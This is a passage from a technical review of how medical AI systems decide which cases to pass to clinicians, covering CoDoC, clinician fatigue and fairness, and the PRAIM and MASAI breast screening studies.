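Mozannar and Sontag suggest training a model on the cases that humans labeled, then using it to predict where they would have erred on the cases they did not label. They tested this on everyday photographs with simulated human labels, and the system was 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.1% for a method that compared separate confidence scores. But they chose the labeled photographs at random, and Leitão and colleagues argue that the method fails when an earlier deferral rule chose the cases, which is the usual situation in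 a hospital that already uses one.

The correct answer may also be missing from the record, and the gaps aren't random. A dermatologist who judges a mole harmless usually won't order the biopsy that could prove them wrong, so their missed melanomas are less likely to enter the record than their false alarms. A rule trained on that record could overestimate *q* for the patients whose melanomas the dermatologist tends to miss.

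The reference answer should also come from someone other than the clinician the rule is learning about. *DeferredSeg* (2026), which defers parts of a medical image to experts instead of the whole image, shows how hard this is with small datasets. Some of its tests use real clinicians' outlines of organs and other structures. In two of the datasets, the reference came from clinicians other than the experts. In a third, it was a consensus of the same three clinicians who acted as the experts, which probably makes them look more accurate than they are.

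### Clinicians who tire

The formula treats *q* as fixed for a given patient, but a radiologist may read the same film differently at 8 a.m. and at noon. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their deferral rule depends on the time and on whether the clinician was right on recent deferred cases, so the model defers fewer cases when the clinician is doing badly.

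In a chest X-ray test, this raised the average AUROC from 0.792 to about 0.837. The radiologist was simulated, however. Mou and colleagues based the radiologist's decline on a study of residents over a working week, then exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the size of the gain is little evidence of what a real department would see. They also tested the method on real answers from three people labeling everyday photographs. It improved accuracy by 0.8 to 3.8 points, although the smallest gain could be due to chance.

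Most of the benefit seems to come from knowing the usual pattern of decline. In the simulated version of the photograph test, withholding all feedback about recent answers reduced performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback was more useful when the person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. However, once a system stops deferring to a tired clinician, it gets no feedback showing that they have recovered. A manager could also easily use a running record of each clinician's mistakes for other purposes, and Mou and colleagues want hospitals to use it only for deferral decisions.

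*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models fatigue as a result of the deferrals themselves. Each deferral adds 1 to a workload counter, and as the counter rises, the simulated expert's accuracy first improves through warming up, then falls. After the warm-up, each deferral makes the expert slightly worse at later cases, which the simple rule ignores. The system can therefore be right to keep a case that the expert would handle a little better, so that the expert is less tired for a harder one later in the day. Zhang and colleagues train the rule by trial and error over whole sessions, with upper and lower limits on the number of deferrals. Their method beat earlier ones at the same coverage, but in a simulation where short breaks do not reduce the expert's fatigue.

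### Several clinicians, or a new one

Hospitals rarely have just one clinician to defer to. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) gives the example of a system that passes films to the on-call radiologist. A standard system works only if that radiologist's past readings were in the training data, so it has no basis for judging a locum or a new colleague. The paper proposes training on many experts and assuming that the new one resembles them.

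*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) describes a method intended to reduce the data this takes. The model summarizes an expert's strengths and weaknesses from a few past answers and predicts where that expert will be right. In the test with the least data, it had 20 labeled images per expert. With more examples, the resulting systems performed nearly as well as those trained on complete records. However, the ten experts were synthetic, and the images showed things like clothes and traffic signs. Each expert was always right on about 80% of the categories and always wrong on the rest, which is a much easier pattern to learn from 20 examples than a real doctor's mistakes.

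Adding more experts can also make training harder, a problem that *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) calls underfitting. One possible reason is the form of the surrogate loss. If each expert has a separate defer output and loss term, the target share for the top diagnosis falls from *p*/(1 + *q*) to *p*/(1 + the sum of all the experts' *q* values). With ten experts who are each right 90% of the time, that share is at most 0.1, which leaves a weak signal for learning the diagnosis itself.

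*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) avoids this training. It uses conformal prediction to find ambiguous cases, then picks the best-suited expert for each based on a small test of each expert's skills. When data was scarce, the method matched or beat trained rules with up to 91.3% fewer expert labels.

Both choosing the best expert for each case and choosing between one expert and the model ignore how busy people are. Leitão and colleagues note that if one person is better than their colleagues at everything, the standard method would send that person every deferred case. A sensible department would give them only the hardest cases.

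### Bias in deferral

Deferring to a human can make a system less fair even if the human is fairer than the model. Mozannar and Sontag found this in a test on offensive tweets. Their classifier's rate of wrongly flagging tweets was 22.6 percentage points higher for African-American English than for other tweets, while their simulated human reviewer's gap was only 3 points. When they combined the two with a rule that compared separate confidence scores, the gap grew to 44.9 points. With a different reviewer, who made more mistakes on the other tweets, the combined gap was 15.1 points. So the fairness of the whole system can't be inferred from the fairness of its parts.

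Madras and colleagues had proposed addressing this by adding a penalty to the training loss for differences in error rates between groups. If a doctor's decisions are biased against some patients, the rule can then learn to defer to the doctor less often for those patients. In their simulations, this balanced accuracy and fairness better than a rule that ignored the decision-maker. The method requires the hospital to record each patient's group. It also requires correct answers that don't share the doctor's bias, but the answers used in medicine may come from other doctors who do.

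The deferral rule can also create a bias that the clinician didn't have before. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays with expert readings (so Sun and colleagues were probably not the first to use such data). Only 3.2% of the training films showed a pneumothorax. The methods deferred about 10% of all films, but between 38% and 48% of those with a pneumothorax. This is good for the patients whose films reached a doctor, although more than half of the pneumothorax cases stayed with the model. But the doctor then sees a very different mix of films from the one that arrives at the hospital.

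To test whether the mix of cases affects people's judgment, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 members of the public to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. People were 72% accurate on the smooth galaxies when these made up half the set, 62% when they made up 90% of it, and 79% when they made up only 10%. This is probably because people expect a reasonable mixture of answers, so after a long run of "smooth" they start to doubt themselves and switch.

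Radiologists might react differently. They have far more training than these volunteers, and other research on visual search, including in breast screening, has found the opposite problem, that people miss targets because they are rare. Either effect would undermine the formula, because *q* would depend on which other cases the rule defers as well as on the patient. A rule trained on readings from an ordinary worklist would then use the wrong *q* from its first day. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that deferred cases may be an uneven mix, but they did not test whether a warning helps.

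## Adding a deferral rule to a finished diagnostic model

Mozannar and Sontag's method trains the predictor and the deferral rule together, so it needs access to the predictor's parameters. A hospital that buys diagnostic software rarely has that access. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, name four obstacles: regulation, engineering effort, limits on sharing data, and the maker's intellectual property. They call such a product a locked model. The hospital can send it an image and read the score it returns, but can't change how it works.

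Developers can add a deferral rule to a finished diagnostic model as a wrapper. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) calls this the two-stage setting, in which the predictor is already trained and fixed and only the deferral rule is learned. The predictor therefore can't learn to specialize in the cases that clinicians get wrong. But a hospital can retune the rule for its own patients without changing the approved product, and can use the same method on products from different makers.

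### How CoDoC divides up the scores

CoDoC, short for Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow, is a wrapper of this kind that Google and DeepMind researchers published in 2023. It is the design from the start of this report in which a second model sees only the predictor's score. Building one takes four steps:

1. Run the locked model on past cases that it was not trained on. For each case, record the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy. The images themselves are not needed.
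2. Split the cases into four groups: sick patients the clinician flagged, sick patients the clinician missed, healthy patients the clinician cleared, and healthy patients the clinician wrongly flagged. Estimate how the scores are distributed in each group.
3. Use the four distributions to calculate, for every possible score, how much would be gained by deferring. This is the advantage function.
4. Defer wherever the advantage is positive. The scores at which it crosses zero are the borders of the deferral region.

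The advantage function depends on how much the hospital cares about missed disease compared with false alarms. It sets a weight λ between 0 and 1, and the rule maximizes λ · sensitivity + (1 − λ) · specificity. Deferring a case changes the result only if the clinician disagrees with the AI, so only disagreements count. Below the operating point, where the AI would clear the patient, the advantage of deferring at score *z* is

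A(*z*) = λ · S₁(*z*) − (1 − λ) · H₁(*z*)

S₁(*z*) is the share of all sick patients who score near *z* and whom the clinician flags, and H₁(*z*) is the share of all healthy patients who score near *z* and whom the clinician wrongly flags. Above the operating point, where the AI would report disease, deferring helps the healthy patients whom the clinician clears (H₀) and harms the sick ones whom the clinician misses (S₀):

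A(*z*) = (1 − λ) · H₀(*z*) − λ · S₀(*z*)

Here is an invented example with λ = 0.5 and an operating point of 0.5:

| Score near | AI's answer | Sick patients on whom the clinician disagrees | Healthy patients on whom the clinician disagrees | Advantage of deferring | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Healthy | 0.2% | 3% | −0.014 | AI |
| 0.30 | Healthy | 4% | 1% | +0.015 | Clinician |
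| 0.60 | Disease | 1% | 2% | +0.005 | Clinician |
| 0.95 | Disease | 2% | 0.2% | −0.009 | AI |

The advantage crosses zero somewhere between 0.05 and 0.30 and again between 0.60 and 0.95, so the AI handles cases at both ends of the scale and the clinician handles those in the middle. As in the previous section, the rule compares who is more likely to be right, but it weights the two kinds of error separately. In screening, λ must be chosen carefully because at λ = 0.5, misclassifying one percent of the sick counts as much as misclassifying one percent of the healthy, and the UK test described below had about 61 healthy women for every one with cancer.

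### Why the distributions need smoothing

A simpler method is threshold search, which tries many pairs of cut-offs and keeps the pair that performs best on the past cases. However, many pairs can tie for best, because only cases on which the AI and the clinician disagree affect the result, and few of those involve disease. For UK breast screening, Dvijotham and colleagues fitted CoDoC's rule on 12,169 cases, of which only 243 were cancers, and the AI and the clinician will have agreed on many of those.

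Suppose the AI gave a score of 0.30 to a cancer that it missed and the radiologist caught. The next lower score on which they disagreed is 0.18, for a healthy woman whom the radiologist wrongly flagged. The lower border of the deferral region could then be anywhere between 0.18 and 0.30 without changing performance on these cases. Each choice would send a different set of future women to a radiologist, and there is no basis in the data for preferring one.

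CoDoC avoids the tie by using kernel density estimation, which replaces each recorded score with a small bump and adds the bumps into a smooth curve. The curve crosses zero at definite points. Very narrow bumps turn the method back into threshold search, while very wide ones blur real differences between scores. Dvijotham and colleagues chose the amount of smoothing by testing candidate values on the other 48,586 cases in their UK development data.

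In practice, the smoothing mattered less than this argument suggests. With the large UK and tuberculosis datasets, threshold search gave almost the same results, so 243 cancers were apparently enough to tune it without smoothing. CoDoC did better only on a US dataset with 26 cancers for tuning, which may well be closer to what a single hospital has. Dvijotham and Cemgil say that training typically takes just a few hundred examples, but at the UK rate of cancer, 500 ordinary screening cases would include about ten cancers.

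### Results on past mammograms

The main test used mammograms of 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. In the UK, two readers interpret each mammogram. The second can see the first reader's opinion, and a third may arbitrate. Dvijotham and colleagues had records of these decisions, so they could work out what would have happened if CoDoC had chosen which women's mammograms went to the readers.

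| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for more detection | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for fewer false alarms | 64.4% | 96.5% |

(The sensitivities look low partly because they count cancers found up to 39 months later, which is after the next three-yearly screen.)

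The fourth row shows the main result. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives than double reading, with no loss of detection. They also report 66% less work for clinicians, because readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The specificities in the table imply a slightly smaller drop in false positives, from roughly 990 to 790, or about 20%. Beating double reading on both measures with a third of the labor would still be impressive if it held up in a clinic.

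The other two versions involve trade-offs. The one set for more detection would have caught about 14 more cancers than double reading and caused about 250 more false alarms. The version that defers to a single reader needs only 0.15 readings per woman. It would have caught about 13 fewer cancers than double reading and caused about 100 fewer false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues describe its accuracy as superior to double reading, but many screening programs would not. Their statistical tests are also lenient, because a loss of up to 5 percentage points counts as no worse. A 5-point drop in specificity here would more than double the false alarms.

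The rule held up fairly well when the readers or patients changed. It improved sensitivity, specificity or both for each UK reader whose data had not been used to fit it. The same locked AI performed clearly worse on women from a US community screening center, where a single reader normally interprets each exam. The researchers refitted only the deferral rule, using local cases that included 139 cancers. The combined system could then match the US readers' sensitivity of 50.0% while raising specificity from 88.0% to 91.2% and requiring 55% fewer readings. In a second US dataset, with an AI from a different developer, specificity rose from 84.5% to 90.9% and sensitivity stayed at the readers' 96.7%. That test set had only about 30 cancers, so one more missed cancer would have lowered sensitivity by about 3 points.

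CoDoC also deferred more often for UK women over 70, although it had no information about age, so more of their scores must have fallen in the deferral region. The AI's specificity for these women was much worse than the reader's, and deferral recovered much of the difference but not all of it. A rule that uses only the score has to treat two women with the same score in the same way, even if the AI is far less reliable for one of them.

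All of these tests were retrospective. Dvijotham and Cemgil describe the research as "purely theoretical", with no use in real clinics. The readers had interpreted the mammograms as part of their ordinary work, before any deferral rule was applied. If they had received only the deferred cases, they might have read them differently, for the reasons given in the previous section, and historical records can't show by how much.

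### When the score can't help

The tuberculosis evaluation is in some ways more informative, because CoDoC partly failed. At three screening centers in Dhaka, Bangladesh, 23,954 people had both a chest X-ray and a sputum test for the disease. Clinics can use the X-ray to decide who needs the sputum test, so each false positive wastes a sputum test. Dvijotham and colleagues tried CoDoC with five commercial AI products, using data from half the people to fit the deferral rule and data from the other half to test it.

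For three products, CoDoC raised specificity by 2.7, 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points over the AI alone, with almost the same sensitivity. This reduced false positives by about 5% to 13% and required a radiologist to read roughly one film in three or four. The two best products showed no real gain, because specificity rose by 2.9 and 2.6 points but sensitivity fell by 1.3 and 1.0 points. A clinic could probably have made a similar trade-off by moving the product's operating point.

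To find out whether a better rule could have succeeded, the researchers deliberately fitted CoDoC to the answers in the test set and allowed it up to ten separate deferral regions. This gave an approximate upper limit on the performance of any rule that uses only the AI's score. For the two best products, the limit was barely above the performance of the AI alone.

This useful check takes little effort, because a hospital can run it on past cases before it adopts a deferral rule. If the rule brings no gain even with an unfair advantage, it won't bring one without it. That result shows only that the score doesn't identify the cases where radiologists would help, not that there are no such cases. A rule that also used the film might identify them. Radiologists may also notice other diseases that a tuberculosis product doesn't cover.

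In the two-stage setting, the deferral rule can use the image. The usual training loss adds a term for each option that would have been right on a given case, such as keeping the case or sending it to a particular expert, so the rule learns to favor options that tend to succeed on similar cases. This loss resembles the one in the previous section, but it does not train the diagnostic model. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) tests such rules with up to three experts, but it uses standard datasets of everyday images and house numbers, so it provides little evidence about medical use.

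### Choosing whether to show the AI's advice

In CoDoC, the clinician reads a deferred case without seeing the AI's output. A hospital could show the clinician that output, which would help if the AI detects something the clinician would miss but do harm if it misleads them. Some newer systems therefore choose among three options for each case: the AI decides, a clinician decides alone, or a clinician decides after seeing the AI's output.

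Training such a rule requires records of the same films read with and without AI, and these are rare. The main public source is Collab-CXR, which Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*. It covers 227 radiologists, with an average of 22 years of experience, who read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past cases at Stanford. They saw the film alone, with the patient's history, with AI predictions, or with both, in random order. They used a slider to give the probability of each possible finding. Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York supplied the reference standard.

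Sun and colleagues used this dataset for the three-way rule in the previous section, which they call learning to defer with guidance. (They name the AI as CheXbert, which labels written reports, but Moehring and colleagues say that the predictions came from CheXpert, a model that reads the X-ray itself, as does *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, a study of the same 324 cases.)

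Adding the third option raised accuracy from about 92% to 97.5%, which removed about two-thirds of the errors, but the experiment gives no evidence that choosing a reader for each film contributed to this gain. As the previous section noted, the rule did just as well when it knew only the name of the finding. Information about the film itself didn't help either. When Sun and colleagues gave their best type of rule a general numerical summary of each image, accuracy fell to between 93% and 94%. Image features tailored to each finding brought it back to 97.4% at most.

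It is also odd that two-way deferral did not improve on the AI alone. The AI beat the unaided radiologists by a wide margin on some findings, such as fluid around the lungs, yet the two were almost tied overall. The radiologists must therefore have beaten the AI on other findings, and sending each finding to whichever was better at it should have scored above 92%. Sun and colleagues suspect that their two-way rule overfitted, meaning that it learned quirks of its training set. If so, the failure is better explained by training on only 324 films than by a lack of complementary strengths between radiologists and AI. The standard loss for two-stage deferral also did poorly in the three-way version, reaching 94.4% at best. The rule that scored 97.5% was trained with a simpler loss, to predict whether each option would be right.

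The composite reader is another limitation, because a real hospital would send the X-ray to whoever is on duty. Sun and colleagues repeated the test on two larger collections of X-rays and reached 98.8% and 96.9%, compared with 90% to 94% for each option alone. However, they had to simulate the AI and the AI-assisted readers in these tests, and they gave each a separate error rate for each finding, which built in the pattern that a fixed list can exploit.

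Sun and colleagues also describe their work as the first test of learning to defer on real medical images with human readings. CoDoC had already used the recorded opinions of clinicians in three countries, on far more patients, although its deferral rule did not use the images themselves. Their claim to be first is easier to defend for the optional AI advice, which CoDoC did not offer.

*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) offers a somewhat better test of case-by-case routing on the same X-rays. The model learns to predict the result of each of the three options for a given X-ray. When the system is in use, it subtracts a penalty for using the radiologist's time, then picks the option with the best expected result. The penalty can be changed without retraining, so a department could raise it on a busy night and lower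 it on a quiet one.

They trained the model on 259 X-rays and tested it on 65, for two findings. They scored each answer by how close the stated probability was to the truth, from 0 to 1, so their scores are not comparable with the accuracies above. With no charge for the radiologist's time, the results were:

| | Airspace opacity | Cardiomediastinal abnormality |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.697 | 0.768 |
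| Radiologist with AI, every film | 0.771 | 0.743 |
| Gao and colleagues' rule | 0.795 | 0.768 |
| Share of films the rule sent to a radiologist | 94% | 78% |

For abnormalities of the heart and the center of the chest, the rule sent 78% of films to a radiologist but only matched the AI alone. The paper reports a gain of 0.025 for this finding because its comparison system must use the same option for both findings. A fixed list would have given this finding to the AI and saved the radiologist's time.

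For airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs), the rule gained 0.024 over always using a radiologist with AI. It sent 39 films to a radiologist without AI and 22 to a radiologist with AI, and left 4 to the AI alone. This is some evidence that choosing who reads each film can help, but it comes from one finding and 65 X-rays. The rule also responded sensibly by sending fewer films to radiologists as the penalty per reading rose. At a penalty of 0.02, it sent 54% of the films to a radiologist for opacity and one of the 65 for the other finding. At 0.10, it sent none for either finding.

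### Deferring with written reasons

When a language model defers a case, it can provide an explanation as well as an answer. In *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, Strong, Men and Noble (2025) built a "guided deferral" system that reads written radiology reports and records whether each of several conditions is present. One of their datasets had 100 reports of spinal MRI scans. For each report, the model had to determine whether each of three kinds of narrowing was present at each of six levels of the spine, for a total of 1,800 yes-or-no questions.

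The system estimates the probability of each condition in two ways. The language model includes a probability in its written answer, and a small separate network calculates another from the model's internal activations. The system can use either figure or their average. It measures confidence as 2 · |*p* − 0.5|, so a probability of 0.6 gives a confidence of 0.2 and a probability of 0.95 gives 0.9. The system sends cases with confidence below a chosen threshold to a human, along with the model's answer and its best reason for and against the condition. Like the uncertainty-based rules earlier in this report, this rule ignores the human's track record.

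Strong and colleagues wanted a model that a hospital could run on modest hardware without sending patient data to an outside company. They took a 13-billion-parameter model derived from Llama 2 (now several generations old) and trained it on the answers of a 70-billion-parameter version, after discarding any that contradicted the human labels. On the spinal reports, the small model's stated probabilities gave an F1 score of 0.88, those derived from its activations gave 0.93, and the average of the two gave 0.94. The activ
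ation-based probabilities are therefore worth having, but a hospital using a locked commercial model usually can't get them because the maker does not expose the activations.

Twenty researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none of them specialists in spinal disorders, tested the guidance. Each answered the 30 questions about which the model was least certain, roughly 5% of the test set. They gave their own answer first, and if it differed from the model's, they saw the model's guidance and could change their answer. All 20 became more accurate with guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. They were also more likely to switch when the model was right than when it was wrong, so they weren't simply accepting its answers.

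Asking for the human's answer first is sensible because it keeps the model from influencing their initial reading. But participants then saw guidance only when they disagreed with the model, so those who had made the same mistake as the model got no warning. Those who did see guidance learned both that the model disagreed and why. No comparison group learned only of the disagreement, so the written reasons may have added little beyond a prompt to look again.

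## Deferral in breast cancer screening

CoDoC's mammography results came from old records. Researchers in Germany and Sweden have tested related designs on women attending screening, and one German product now has European certification to clear some women without a radiologist.

### Two readers, recalls and interval cancers

In Germany, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either suspects cancer, they discuss the case with a senior colleague in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall her for further tests such as ultrasound. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women. Of every 1,000 women screened, about 118 had their case sent to a conference, 42 were recalled, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had cancer.

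A second reader doubles the work for a fairly small gain. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one more per 2,300 women.

Even with two readers, the German program detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The rest are mostly interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round. Some grew after the mammogram, but Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 30% were already highly suspicious on the earlier images. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening, so their rate is an important test of any system that lets radiologists read less. Measuring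 it takes about two years of follow-up.

The German study, PRAIM, and the Swedish trial, MASAI, gave radiologists different amounts of reading. The newly certified product, made by the Berlin company Vara, goes further than either:

| | Exams the AI rates as low risk | Exams in between | Exams the AI rates as most suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | Two radiologists, with a "normal" tag | Two radiologists, with no AI advice | Two radiologists, with an alert if one sees nothing suspicious |
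| MASAI | One radiologist | One radiologist, with suspicious areas marked | Two radiologists, with suspicious areas marked |
| Vara's autonomous triage | Nobody | At least one radiologist | At least one radiologist |

Only autonomous triage, in which the AI decides some exams alone and passes the rest to radiologists, is deferral in the strict sense. In PRAIM, radiologists still read every exam, so the AI decided none alone (zero coverage). In MASAI, the AI determined how many radiologists would read each exam but never decided the result.

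### Decision referral

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) first simulated PRAIM's design, which they called decision referral, in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. As in CoDoC, the AI decides exams that score below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and the radiologist decides the rest.

They chose the two thresholds on held-out exams by looking at how well the AI and the radiologist did together. In their main version, the lower threshold was set for a sensitivity of 97% and the upper one for a specificity of 98%. They then tested it on 82,851 exams from two screening centers that had supplied no training data:

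| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI alone was worse than the average radiologist on both measures, but the two combined did better than either alone. This is a good example of complementarity, because the AI was more accurate than radiologists on the exams where it was confident. It also correctly cleared 63.0% of the exams by itself.

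The simulation made some generous assumptions. It treated the AI's confident answers as final, so the results do not measure how radiologists would respond to them. Screening had detected every cancer in the data, so the test could not show whether the AI would catch cancers that both readers had missed. The simulation also used a single radiologist as the comparison, although German screening uses two. Vara funded the work and employed several of the researchers.

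### PRAIM

For PRAIM, Vara's software kept the two thresholds but left all decisions to radiologists. It tagged 56.7% of exams as normal, and radiologists could see the tag in their worklist before opening the images. About 1.5% of exams were suspicious enough to trigger what Vara calls the safety net. Radiologists first read these exams without AI advice. If they called an exam unsuspicious, the software showed an alert that marked the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider, and they could accept or reject the suggestion. The remaining exams got neither a tag nor an alert.

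Showing the alert late means that it can't influence the radiologist's first reading. The "normal" tag has no such protection.

The study ran at 12 screening centers from July 2021 to February 2023, with 119 radiologists. It was not randomized; radiologists chose for each exam whether to use Vara's viewer or their usual software. An exam counted as AI-supported if at least one of its readers used Vara's viewer. The AI group had 260,739 women and the control group had 201,079.

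Eisemann and colleagues report adjusted detection rates of 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000.

More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the extra detection may therefore be overdiagnosis, which leads to unnecessary treatment. The paper doesn't report interval cancer results, which would help show whether it is.

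The safety net's contribution is easier to trace. In the AI group:

- 3,959 exams were suspicious enough to trigger it.
- Radiologists saw an alert in 2,233 of these.
- They accepted the alert in 1,077.
- 541 of those women were recalled, and 204 had cancer.

The figure of 204 is better read as an upper limit on the cancers that the alerts added. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, which is probably too strong. An alert appears when one radiologist calls the exam unsuspicious, but the other might still have flagged it, and that alone would have sent the case to a conference. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts also pointed to cancers.

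### How radiologists' choices could bias the result

During the study, the researchers learned that some radiologists used Vara's viewer to read the exams tagged normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer initially couldn't zoom all four images together, and because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had marked the images in the same software. This put too many easy exams in the AI group, so the researchers had to replace their planned analysis.

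Suppose two radiologists use the AI viewer for 80 of 100 exams tagged normal and for 40 of 100 untagged exams. Untagged exams then make up a third of the AI group (40 of 120) but three-quarters of the control group (60 of 80). In PRAIM, untagged exams contained about 14 cancers per 1,000, compared with 0.17 per 1,000 among tagged exams. The control group would therefore have far more cancers per exam even if the AI had no effect.

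Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this with overlap weighting. They estimated each exam's chance of being in the AI group from the AI's tag and which radiologists read the exam, then weighted the exam by its chance of being in the other group. In the example, the 80 tagged exams in the AI group count for 0.2 each and the 20 in the control group for 0.8 each, so both total 16. The untagged exams total 24 in each group (40 × 0.6 and 60 × 0.4). Both groups now have the same mix of tagged and untagged exams, and radiologists who nearly always or nearly never used the AI have little influence on the result.

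Weighting roughly doubled the gap in detection rates, which were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without it before the adjustment. It also removed an apparent disadvantage in recall, where the raw rates were 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without it. Correcting the known bias would be expected to widen the detection gap. It doesn't explain the change in recall, because the AI group had more easy exams and so should have had fewer recalls before weighting. That change presumably reflects differences between the radiologists who used the AI often and those who didn't.

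Several other methods of adjustment gave similar results. The researchers also ran a placebo analysis, which should find no effect if the adjustment works. The estimated difference was 0.8%, which is reassuring, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias more than half as large as the reported gain is still possible.

### The exams tagged normal

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an exam tagged normal, 30 seconds on an unclassified one and 99 seconds on one that triggered the safety net. The mean was 39 seconds for tagged exams and 67 seconds for untagged ones. Some of this difference would probably exist without AI, because normal exams are easier to read. The researchers could not measure reading times in the control group, so PRAIM can't show how much time the tag itself saved.

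In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 exams that the software tagged normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 exams that the software rated normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. The difference may mean little, because the numbers of cancers are small and the groups had different mixes of radiologists. But it is also consistent with the tag making some radiologists look less carefully.

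Eisemann and colleagues then simulated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged exams. The number of readings would have fallen by 56.7%. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower.

The simulation looks so favorable because radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose exams had the tag to find those 20 cancers. That is about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with about six for the other exams in the AI group. If the tag made radiologists less careful, the true loss would be larger than 20, but even at the control group's rate it would be about 36 cancers, or 2% of those found in the AI group.

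However, the simulation counts only the cancers that radiologists found. A cancer that the AI and both radiologists missed is absent from these figures and will appear later as an interval cancer or at the next screen. The simulation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining exams just as well without the easy ones in between, which earlier sections gave some reason to doubt.

### MASAI

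The MASAI trial provides stronger evidence because it randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. Its AI system, Transpara, scored each exam from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they read the images first without marks, then with the suspicious areas marked. They were to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

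An early analysis by Lång and colleagues covered the first 80,033 women. In the AI group, the cancers were heavily concentrated at the top of the scale:

| AI score | Exams | Readers | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

As a result, radiologists did 44.3% fewer readings in the AI group (46,345) than in the control group (83,231). The six cancers in the first row are 2.5% of the 244 found in the AI group, which gives a rough estimate of the share of cancers radiologists would miss if they left low-scoring exams unread.

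The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, reading, report on a trial that randomized 105,934 women:

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
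| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The margin allowed up to 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). AI-supported reading narrowly passed because the upper limit of 18% was below the 20% margin.

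The trial therefore gives good evidence that halving the reading of most mammograms does not cause a large rise in interval cancers. It does not establish that AI reduces them, because the difference between 82 cases with AI and 93 without it could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announced "fewer missed cancer cases". Non-inferiority also does not mean that the two methods are equal. The trial does not rule out an 18% rise in interval cancers, which a program might consider unacceptable even though it would mean only about 3 more per 10,000 women.

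The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48). Gommers and colleagues present these differences as descriptive, so they are encouraging but not firm findings.

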